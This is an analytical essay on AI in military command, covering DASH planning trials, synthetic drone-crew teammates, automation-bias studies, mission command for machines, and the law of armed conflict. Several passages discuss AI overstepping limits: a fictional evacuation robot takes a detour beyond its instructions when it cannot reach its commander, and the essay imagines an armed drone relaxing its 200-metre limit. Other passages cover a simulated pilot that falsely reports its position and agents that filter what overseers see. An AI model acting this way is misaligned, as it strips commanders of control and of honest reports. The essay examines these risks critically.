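Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs DASH, was more reserved. He told reporters that the software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff had taken 16 minutes to produce three, but that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses his figures to calculate that the software was 400 times faster, and describes its errors as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for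 cloud.

His remarks and the official release can both be right, because software that is as accurate as people may still produce many bad plans if people also produce many.

The third round, in September 2025, suggests that they do, at least under pressure. American, Canadian and British participants planned whole courses of action, such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to a new base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

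This is the most impressive result in the series, but it compares the best of several tools with typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports other reasons for the gap, given by Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot or misremembered it. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, and this preparation may be hard to repeat when the facts change by the minute.

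The organisers simulated weather by hand, through events such as airfield closures and delays. The test that produced the 97% figure may therefore have done little to check for the kind of error Claude described in the second round's plans.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. The other 12 steps limit how much time a faster tool can save. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take 247 minutes, and cutting one step to one minute would save only about 7% of that. Software for the other steps could save more, but each step would need its own test.

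The latest round took place in July 2026, according to Air Combat Command's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026). A member of the Space Force led a joint crew, and the rules of engagement changed while the crew worked. Ohlund described a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would test judgement better than the earlier rounds did. However, the account gives no figures for speed, options or valid plans.

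| DASH round | Task | Speed | Number of options | Share usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Judge which actions are open | Team decides seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions | Error rate "on par" with people |
| Summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | 30 times as many | "On par" with people; 70% in one case |
| September 2025 | Plan a course of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | No figure | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
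| July 2026 | Joint air and space problems | No figure | No figure | No figure |

More options also take longer to check. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to check one hour's output. In practice, she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter more than the number of solutions.

### A program in the pilot's seat

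The DASH tools gave people advice. An older series of experiments in Arizona comes closer to testing whether a machine can take a person's place, because a program served as one of three crew members.

The crew flew a simulated drone and photographed targets, communicating by text chat. The navigator told the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer negotiated a height and speed, and the photographer then reported whether the picture was good. The US Air Force's research laboratory built the synthetic pilot on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that predates large language models.

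Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared three groups of ten crews each. In one group the pilot was a computer program, and in another it was a human novice. In the third, an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Students filled the other roles, and each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes.

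| Average result | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, out of 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) reports that mixed crews performed as well as novice human crews over a whole mission but processed targets less efficiently. "As well as" here means the difference in mission scores was small enough to be due to chance. With only ten crews in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

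Before the experiment, the program scored 889 in 120 trial runs with simple software partners, well above the novice pilots' average. It scored 608 with human partners. The program could evidently fly the aircraft, but it struggled to fly as part of a human crew.

Communication may explain this result. In the chat logs, crews with the program gave fewer status updates and repeated their requests more often. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, points out that effective crews send more information than they ask for, because members anticipate what the others need. Over the five missions, the novice human crews roughly halved how often they asked about each other's status. The mixed crews asked less often at first, but did not ask less as they gained experience.

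Two features of the experiment probably made the program look better than it was. It couldn't follow ordinary chat, so the students had to use set phrases. It also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. Using estimates is reasonable for studying teamwork, but a real crew would have had to manage without a pilot in those missions.

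The same group summarises two related experiments in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). In the first, the researchers told ten crews that their pilot was a machine, although it was a person in another room. Ten other crews knew that their pilot was human. The misled crews liked their pilot more and felt less burdened, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. The researchers picked the pilots at random in both groups, so these differences came from what the crews were told rather than from the pilots' ability.

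In the other experiment, a trained experimenter imitated the synthetic pilot for 20 crews. During the missions, displays sometimes lost information and the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages. Near the end of the last mission, the pilot behaved as though an enemy had hacked it, flying to a dangerous site while claiming to be somewhere else. Over time, crews got better at handling the faulty displays but worse at handling the pilot's misunderstandings, and they responded poorly to the cyber-attack. The experiment had no all-human comparison group, so crews might have been fooled just as easily by a human pilot who lied.

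### Newer tests of substitution

Current language models can follow ordinary chat, so people no longer need set phrases to communicate with them. It is less clear that a better grasp of language improves teamwork. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) reviewed British and American defence research and concluded that machines still fall short of being team members. People and machines mostly work side by side on separate functions, in predictable conditions.

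*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of work on remotely controlled ships and aircraft, reports that mixed teams score significantly lower than human teams on coordinated awareness of a situation. It attributes this to machines that fail to anticipate and coordinate, especially during unexpected events. But in the earlier tests by Cooke and colleagues, crews with the program scored no worse on awareness than novice human crews, and only the crews with an expert pilot scored better.

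*Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* describes a flight-simulator study of two automated pilots, one of which took more initiative than the other. A human operator who was not a pilot ran a maritime surveillance mission while the software flew the aircraft. One version flew from point to point, and the operator had to intervene to keep it away from enemy ships. The other avoided the ships by itself. With the second version, the aircraft took less damage and the team performed more predictably, but missions took longer. The study didn't compare either version with a human pilot.

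*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a language model that plans for a swarm of drones. The researchers compared manual control with several versions of the system. The version without human feedback was the fastest, finishing in 387 seconds, and did well on simple tasks but much worse on complex and safety-critical ones. When operators reviewed the plans and flagged problems, the system successfully replanned in 97% of those cases.

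That last figure measures how well the software responds to a correction. It doesn't include the bad plans that operators failed to flag, which are the greater danger if the swarm carries weapons.

### Following wrong advice

Psychologists distinguish two errors people make when checking a machine's advice: automation bias, the tendency to follow the advice even when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example of algorithm aversion from the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

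In an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

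Participants changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Their automation bias also varied with how much they knew about AI. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overrate their understanding of it.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken it earlier, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the civilians. They changed them in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, with no clear difference between human and machine advisers. The civilians responded about equally to all four kinds of adviser.

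Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of these trials. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to this error and think military education may be the reason, though they accept that they can't prove it.

A simpler explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and only two possible answers, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice and little ability to notice when it is bad. The results may therefore reflect skill at the task more than well-judged trust in AI.

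If so, a course on the limits of AI would not be enough to make someone a good checker. The officer at the bridge would also need to stay good at telling a tractor from a military vehicle, and she would get less practice as the ranking program did more of that work.

A more accurate machine may also be harder to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users of a planning tool that is right 97% of the time see very few errors, so they may stop checking for them.

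### When two are worse than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The published DASH results do not include this three-way comparison. The tasks came from many fields, including medicine, and most were not military.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of these different experiments using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large improvement) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23).

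The average hides a large difference between two situations. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment show this clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in both:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
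| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine at the wrong times. This fits the simpler explanation of the West Point results.

In the third DASH round, the best tool far outperformed unaided people. That is the situation in which a person's involvement tended to reduce accuracy, which casts doubt on the idea of a human safeguard. But checking a plan is easier than writing one in a hurry, and an officer whose own plans fail half the time may still notice that a machine's plan sends a helicopter through friendly artillery fire. The DASH releases don't include how many of the machines' bad plans the crews caught.

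Results also depended on the type of task. Pairing reduced performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). There was an apparent gain when the task was to create something open-ended (g = 0.19), though it could be chance. Drafting a plan is more like the open-ended tasks, and approving or rejecting a strike is more like choosing among fixed options, so a force might reasonably expect more from AI in planning than in approval.

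Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference on average. Later work by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, suggests that designs help most when they make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. The rescue-drone study fits part of the pattern, since human feedback helped most where the software alone did badly.

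Most of the pooled experiments predate today's language models, and in more than 95% of the human-AI systems a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rely on. Dividing the task in advance is close to the British advice to divide work by what people and machines each do well, and it needs far more testing.

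### AI in the cockpit

DARPA, the agency behind mosaic warfare, has tested software against human pilots. In its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in simulated close-range gunfights. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors don't provide. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, against a crewed F-16. They did not announce a winner. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with longer-range fights between several aircraft.

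A duel between a pilot and a program shows whether the software can fly and fight, but it shows little about teamwork because the two are opponents. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) at the University of Iowa describes a test with Lockheed Martin that is closer to the wingman idea. A "battle manager" in a cockpit used a touchscreen to assign tasks to AI-controlled aircraft.

Lockheed Martin and the same laboratory have also tested the reverse arrangement, in which AI directs human pilots. Defence Connect reports that during a simulated jamming mission, AI agents told the pilots of two L-29 jet trainers what heading, height and speed to fly, while the pilots worked the controls.

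Both demonstrations show that the arrangement can work at least once. Neither account gives a comparison with an all-human formation.

Pilots also have to be willing to use the software. According to The War Zone, in an earlier DARPA test of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched off his assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. This could have been algorithm aversion or good judgement, depending on whether he was right.

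### Which claims hold up

There is good evidence that machines make planning faster. Every DASH round with published figures showed a large gain in speed, and even the general who criticised the plans agreed about the speed. The same results support the claim that machines produce more options. Both findings apply only to single steps of planning, and mostly to how quickly software makes a recommendation, so they don't show that a whole headquarters would act seven times faster.

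The evidence partly supports the claim about better decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually helps people do better than they would alone, and the third DASH round suggests the same for people facing unfamiliar problems under time pressure. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a team generally combines the best of both partners. When a program fully replaced a member of the drone crew, the crew did about as well as novices and clearly worse than one with an expert.

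None of these tests included an enemy who spent weeks studying the machine and trying to fool it. The closest was the simulated cyber-attack, which most crews handled badly. Participants were also in no danger, and their mistakes killed no one. Fear and exhaustion might make people rely on a machine more or distrust it, and a seven-hour session with students can't show which. Laboratory tasks also usually have a known right answer, whereas an officer in combat may never learn whether the vehicle she destroyed was a threat. The result then can't do much to improve her judgment or the software.

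The claim that humans check machine output effectively has the weakest support, although official statements rely on it heavily. The results of checking depend partly on how many of the machine's plans are sound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, 97% of them sound, and the officer reviewing them catches half of the bad plans but wrongly rejects one sound plan in ten. She stops 15 of the 30 bad plans and rejects 97 good ones. If only 70% of the plans were sound, the same officer would stop 150 bad plans and reject 70 good ones.

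Her review could be worthwhile in both cases, because a bad plan may kill people while rejecting a good one may only cause a delay. But nobody can judge this without knowing how often real officers catch bad plans and how often they reject good ones. The Air Force could measure both in a future DASH round by planting plans with known faults among the software's proposals and recording which plans the crews approve.

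## Can a machine be commanded like a human subordinate?

An officer who checks every proposal a machine makes supervises it far more closely than she would a good sergeant. Western armies try to lead people through mission command, in which the commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and the subordinate chooses the method. If a machine could work the same way, the officer could give it an order and turn to other work.

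*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals developed it mainly because battles had become too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. NATO's definition combines "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution" and adds that the commander need not prescribe the "how". The addition matters most because every army delegates execution, even Russia's, which tends to dictate the method as well. Boyd compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave wide freedom in how to do it. By that standard, a drone flying a stored route is not under mission command.

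### One order at the bridge

Suppose the officer at the bridge has to leave her post at nine. She tells her sergeant, "Stop vehicles crossing the bridge until noon." He knows that a friendly column will cross at about noon to relieve a village on the far side, and that the enemy wants to reach the village first. She gives the same order to a program that controls the attack drone and the jammer.

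| What happens | Sergeant who knows about the column | Program that follows the words |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance arrives at ten | Checks it and lets it cross | Stops it, because it is a vehicle |
| Enemy soldiers carry missiles across on foot | Stops them | Ignores them |
| The friendly column arrives half an hour early | Lets it cross | Stops it |
| The column is late, and an enemy truck arrives at 12:05 | Keeps the bridge closed | Lets the truck cross |
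| Destroying the bridge would be the surest method | Leaves it standing for the column | May destroy it |

A current language-model agent would probably avoid most of these mistakes, especially if it could read the unit's messages about the column. It is more likely to go wrong by inferring too much. It might conclude that the real aim is to isolate the village, and start attacking trucks at a ford five kilometres upstream. The sergeant might think of the ford too, but he would probably know that another unit is watching it and that farmers use it on market days.

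After months of working with the officer, the sergeant shares her orientation, in Boyd's sense, while the program has only what someone has recorded.

The order is also poor because it doesn't state a purpose. Australian doctrine treats the commander's intent, which covers purpose, method and end state, as a condition of mission command. Adding "so that the enemy can't reach the village before our column does" would settle most of the cases in the table. A sergeant who had joined the unit the day before might need that addition as much as the program does.

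### Understanding the purpose

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) compared the principles of mission command in NATO and five English-speaking countries. The six most common were mutual trust, shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. Bunker had assessed in 2020 whether a machine could meet each of these, and answered yes for acceptance of risk, no for mutual trust, and "yes and no" for the other four. Hepworth and colleagues changed those four to yes, with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

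Understanding here means having a working model of the mission, its limits and what the commander wants. Someone also has to translate the commander's intent into a form the machine can act on.

Checking whether it has that model is difficult. Researchers usually measure shared understanding from the human side, with questionnaires about how well people understand the machine. Hepworth and colleagues found that there is no measure or agreed definition of the machine's understanding of people. The officer could ask the program to explain its plan and then test the program on cases like those in the table, much as she would test a new sergeant.

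### Using initiative within limits

Australian doctrine makes initiative a duty. A sergeant would fail in that duty if he let soldiers carry missiles over the bridge because his orders mentioned only vehicles. To be commanded the same way, a machine would need freedom to choose its method, limits on that freedom, and some way to act when those limits conflict with the purpose of its orders.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, enemy missiles make a helicopter rescue too dangerous, and the commander sends him to hospital in a ground robot. The robot offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, tells the robot to put concealment before speed, and asks it to notify her with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The robot slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, and carries on. Then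 a fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The robot sends a message asking for guidance, the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when she finds out.

The paper presents this as what a good human subordinate would have done. That is probably true for an unarmed robot losing a few minutes, but it is a worrying model for an armed one. Suppose the officer allowed the drone to attack only with nobody within 200 metres, and the radio failed just as an enemy truck passed a farmhouse 150 metres from the road. If the drone relaxed its limits to serve the purpose of the mission, it would attack. A force would therefore have to tell the machine which limits are preferences and which it may never relax. Soldiers learn much of that distinction in training, but the robot's 5% rule doesn't include it.

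### Refusing an unlawful order

Suppose that at eleven the officer, who has just lost two soldiers, radios an order to destroy an ambulance leaving the village. The sergeant has a legal duty to refuse. That duty isn't among the mission-command principles that Hepworth and colleagues compared, although the researchers do expect machines to work within legal and ethical "guardrails".

To refuse an unlawful order, a machine would have to recognise the target, apply the law to it, and disobey the person entitled to command it. Engineers could partly achieve this with a fixed rule against attacking any vehicle marked as an ambulance. The rule is easy to test and would work here, but it would fail if the camera missed the marking, and it would protect an ammunition truck that the enemy had painted with a red cross. A machine that refused on its own judgement could handle more cases, but the officer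 couldn't be sure it would obey a lawful order in an emergency. Unlike a sergeant's conscience, either safeguard could also be deleted by someone with access to the software.

People do not reliably refuse unlawful orders either. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, cites psychological research suggesting that people are more willing to harm others when an expert tells them to, and worries that soldiers will come to see machines as that kind of expert. He gives Stanislav Petrov as an example of someone who resisted. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, overrode an automated warning system that had mistaken light reflected off clouds for an incoming missile. Petrov was doubting a machine rather than refusing an unlawful order, but his case shows that a chain of command can lose the chance to question a mistake when no person holds that position.

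### The case for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues build on these principles to propose a replacement for "meaningful human control", which they define as direct oversight of a system with the ability to intervene. Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions modelled on the advance directives that patients write about their medical care. In Hepworth and colleagues' newer version, a machine acts within a commander's intent as a subordinate would, and may divide its task and pass the parts to other machines.

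One reason is that constant oversight needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack. Another is speed. Army Technology quotes an observer of the war in Ukraine who puts the decision cycle at about five minutes for tactical decisions and 30 minutes for operational ones. The officer in the earlier example, who needs 60 seconds to judge an attack, could judge only five attacks in a tactical cycle. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief asks whether the people who review machines' decisions contribute anything. Hepworth and colleagues also argue that their proposal would fit existing institutions better because armed forces already assign responsibility through command.

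Commanding a machine like a human subordinate would take a lot of preparation. In the story, engineers and soldiers had trained, evaluated and certified the robot for this kind of mission months earlier. Commanders would need realistic practice with each system to learn its limits and how to phrase orders for it. The machine would repeat its orders back, report as it went and let people inspect its decisions. Each robot would also have the equivalent of a rank to show which missions it was fit for.

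Verification is the hardest demand to meet. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict everything such a machine will do, so they want designers to shape its constraints and preferences until they match the legal, ethical and doctrinal ones that guide a commander. But checking whether a robot stopped at a minefield is much easier than checking whether it shares a commander's preferences.

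They also acknowledge several difficulties. The commander can have confidence in the robot, even though it can't trust her in return. The more complicated the situation, the more likely the machine is to misread her intent or exceed its limits. Soldiers may also misread the machine. In one example, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, and the troops start treating it like a dog that has picked its favourite human.

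The case is weakest where the answer changes from "yes and no" to "yes". That change rests largely on the evacuation story, in which the robot's good behavior is invented. The proposal is a reasonable design goal, but a field trial in which several commanders gave the same robot vague orders would be much better evidence that a machine can meet it.

### Asking as a calculated move

*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes mathematically how a machine might work for a commander. Command stays with people, although some machines could control other units.

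Many AI systems choose the best action for a single agent and treat everything else as chance. This works for finding the shortest route to a bridge but not the safest one, because an enemy chooses where to wait. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and two years each if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets three years. Whatever the other does, each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by testifying, so both testify and serve two years. Game theorists call this kind of loss the "price of anarchy". Two drones from different makers, each designed to maximise its own hits, might similarly get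 fewer hits between them if they lose contact with each other and chase the same truck.

In the proposed model, each machine estimates the position, abilities and goals of everyone involved, including its commander, and assigns a probability to each possibility. It also estimates what the others believe. It then builds a game from these estimates, solves it, and takes the action that best serves its goals or the commander's intent. Because its estimate of the commander's wishes is uncertain, the best action may be to ask her.

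This invented example leaves out the enemy to keep the arithmetic short. A grey truck approaches the bridge, and the drone's software estimates a 70% chance that the officer would want it destroyed. Destroying the truck scores 10 if she wants it destroyed and −50 if she wants it left alone. Letting it through scores −10 if she wants it destroyed and 0 if she wants it left alone. Asking her subtracts 2 points for lost time.

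- Attacking scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8.
- Letting the truck through scores 0.7 × −10 + 0.3 × 0 = −7.
- Asking, then doing what she wants, scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 2 = 5.

So the drone asks. If the radio is dead, it lets the truck through, because that scores one point higher than attacking. At 75% certainty, attacking would score −5 and letting the truck through −7.5, so the drone would attack. Attacking becomes the higher-scoring choice at about 71%. Whoever sets the scores therefore decides how sure the drone must be before it kills someone.

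In the full model the enemy is also a player, and might jam the radio because it knows that the drone often radios back with questions. The machine would then need to estimate the enemy's estimates, and in theory these levels of estimation never end, although recent work suggests that later ones may matter less and less. The article also warns that self-play, a popular method in which software learns by playing against itself, can fail to find the best strategy in games that mix cooperation with conflict. It recommends that the army start with wargames and doctrine, move on to narrow, repeatable missions, and only later build these ideas into new machines.

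The model describes how a machine would obey better than how it would refuse. It lets a machine prioritize its estimate of what its commander wants, which would help with the grey truck but do harm with the ambulance.

### Johnson: more automation needs more judgement

Johnson argues that the more armed forces automate, the more they will need human judgement at every level. Confining AI to small tactical tasks wouldn't contain its effects, because small events in war can have large political consequences. If the drone at the bridge hit a neutral country's aid truck, that country's ministers might issue threats that same day.

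Johnson expects problems at both ends of the chain of command. General Krulak's phrase "strategic corporal" describes a junior leader whose decisions may have consequences far beyond the battlefield. With AI, Johnson's corporal must also judge in real time whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it is ethical, and whether the system needs adjusting. Johnson doubts better recruiting and training would be enough. At the other end he sees "tactical generals", who can watch a fight live from far away and can't resist directing it. Their junior officers then get little practice in making decisions, and have to make them alone when the enemy cuts the link.

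Part of Johnson's argument is out of date, because he was writing about narrow systems with fixed goals, before armed forces had language-model agents that can adapt a plan when the situation changes. But some of the questions he wanted to keep for people, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives, are about values, and someone still has to answer them however capable the machine is. His worry about meddling generals doesn't depend on the quality of the software either.

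*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* builds on Johnson's argument but draws a more hopeful conclusion. The technology that lets a general interfere can also give a small unit its own analysis when it loses contact with headquarters, and an army that already trusts its junior leaders is well placed to use it that way. But the article also reports that centralising digital tools have slowed down or discouraged subordinates in the French army, so an army would have to make a deliberate and continuing effort to use the technology to support its small units.

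### Davidovic: the machine chooses the question

Meaningful human command requires a machine to interpret an order and break it into smaller tasks. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and chief ethics officer at BABL AI, objects to having this done by language-model agents that combine battlefield data or manage battles where people may die. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control.

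At the bridge, such an agent would decide which road to watch and when it was sure enough not to ask the officer. It would interpret the word "vehicles", break the order into smaller goals, and reorder them as things changed. It might also remember that a grey truck carried ammunition yesterday and treat grey trucks as more suspicious today. When the officer returns, she sees one truck on the screen and a recommendation to attack it. She can say yes or no, but the agent has chosen which option to show her. A written rule about when to consult her may not help, because the language model may also interpret the rule.

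Davidovic compares this to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near a murder and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith. The officer's omission explains the charge better than the prosecutor's signature does. Davidovic's minimum standard is that a person's judgement must be part of the explanation for a strike.

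She considers three replies. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. She answers that the agent's changing goals and memory put too much distance between their choices and any particular strike. The second is that people can monitor the agent in real time, but she thinks no person could follow so much processing without another AI system, which would do its own interpreting. The third is that a person makes the final decision, but she argues that this person is still reasoning about evidence the agent selected.

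Supporters of mission command can point out that a human staff also selects what a commander sees, and that good lieutenants reinterpret orders all the time. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats misunderstood intent first as a problem between people, and then as one between people and machines. This is a good reply to the view that interpretation is dangerous in itself, but it doesn't fully answer Davidovic, because when a lieutenant gets an order wrong, a person's judgement still explains the mistake.

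Her own analogy suggests a partial remedy, which is to give the prosecutor the whole file. The officer could insist on seeing what the agent discarded. That would work well with a dozen reports, but with feeds from hundreds of sensors she would need another agent to search them.

Davidovic thinks a ban would be unrealistic. In her summary for BABL AI, she instead urges governments to stop counting nominal approval as a safety measure, to develop new tests, and to keep the language model out of some parts of the control software. The last measure would suit the 200-metre limit at the bridge, because ordinary code could block any attack that broke the limit, however the agent had interpreted the officer's intent. The code would still depend on sensors to detect people nearby.

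### Will commanders lose the skill?

Mission command also needs a commander who can give good orders. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that heavy use of AI will erode that ability. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. Officers develop it by making decisions for themselves, so an officer who mostly accepts AI recommendations may never acquire it. If commanders all use similar software, they may also share blind spots, and the same deception could work on all of them.

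In the cited research, people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time, even wrong ones. Civilians in the aircraft-recognition test followed only 9% of wrong advice, so the size of the problem seems to depend heavily on the task. Neither figure measures whether skill declined over the years. The argument is plausible, but it needs studies that follow the same officers for much longer.

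Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to make officers explain their decisions in auditable records, to have colleagues challenge their reasoning, and to keep methods that work without computers. Supporters of meaningful human command reply that a commander who has to state a purpose, choose between routes and set limits uses more judgement than one who approves items on a list.

That reply works for the commander in the evacuation story, who presumably learned her job before the robot arrived, but it is less convincing for her successors. Captains learn to write clear orders partly by having received vague ones as lieutenants, and machines may take over many of the tasks lieutenants now practise on. An army that wants to keep the skill could switch the program off for part of every exercise and have a lieutenant carry out orders such as "hold the bridge until noon".

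## What do law and policy require of the people in the team?

The law of armed conflict, also known as the law of war or international humanitarian law, gives an officer who orders "hold the bridge until noon" the same duties whether a lieutenant or a program carries out the order. Its rules on attacks apply to any weapon, and they limit how far a force can treat people and machines alike.

### Duties in an attack

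Distinction means aiming only at military targets. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. *The Law of Targeting*, a paper from a project directed by the lawyer Michael Schmitt, deals with objects and persons separately, and the officer must do the same. For example, a truck full of ammunition is a lawful target, but a farmer walking past it is not.

Under the rule of proportionality, she must not attack the truck if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No treaty sets a formula for weighing one against the other. The program that matches weapons to targets could subtract points for harm to civilians, but someone would have to decide how many to subtract for a farmer's death, which requires the same judgement as the rule itself.

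Precautions are the practical steps that allow the officer to meet the other two duties. She must do what is feasible to check that the truck is military, choose a method and a time that reduce the danger to civilians, and call off the attack if she learns she was wrong. If the jammer would stop an uncrewed vehicle as well as a shell would, she has to consider jamming it.

Allies may have somewhat different duties. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019), a chapter of the US Army and Marine Corps manual on the subject, warns that states' obligations can differ. The UK has joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on attacks in most detail, while the US and Türkiye have not. A targeting program that several allies share may therefore need different settings for each.

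### Duties fall on persons

The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and "do not impose obligations on the weapons themselves". A weapon may determine facts, such as whether an object matches a stored image, but the law does not require it to make legal determinations.

The law limits how far people and programs are interchangeable. If a force gives a program the officer's place in the network, her legal duties stay with the people who decide to use the program and set its limits.

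The American position also permits more autonomy than it may seem. Since the weapon has no duty to distinguish, a drone that can't tell a tractor from a military truck isn't automatically unlawful. An officer could use it on a desert road where she has good reason to think there are no tractors, but not beside a village at harvest time. According to the manual, the duty to take precautions may be more significant when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions.

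Humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN's expert talks on autonomous weapons, told Reuters that the US and Russia think existing law is enough, while others want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability (Reuters, carried by ThePrint, March 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft language under which responsibility cannot pass to machines, but argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons they meaningfully control.

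Both sides agree that a person must judge, but they disagree about how specific the judgement has to be and how long it stays valid. For example, an officer may assess a road correctly at dawn when approving attacks on military trucks there, but by ten o'clock the road may be full of people going to market.

### The American directive

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

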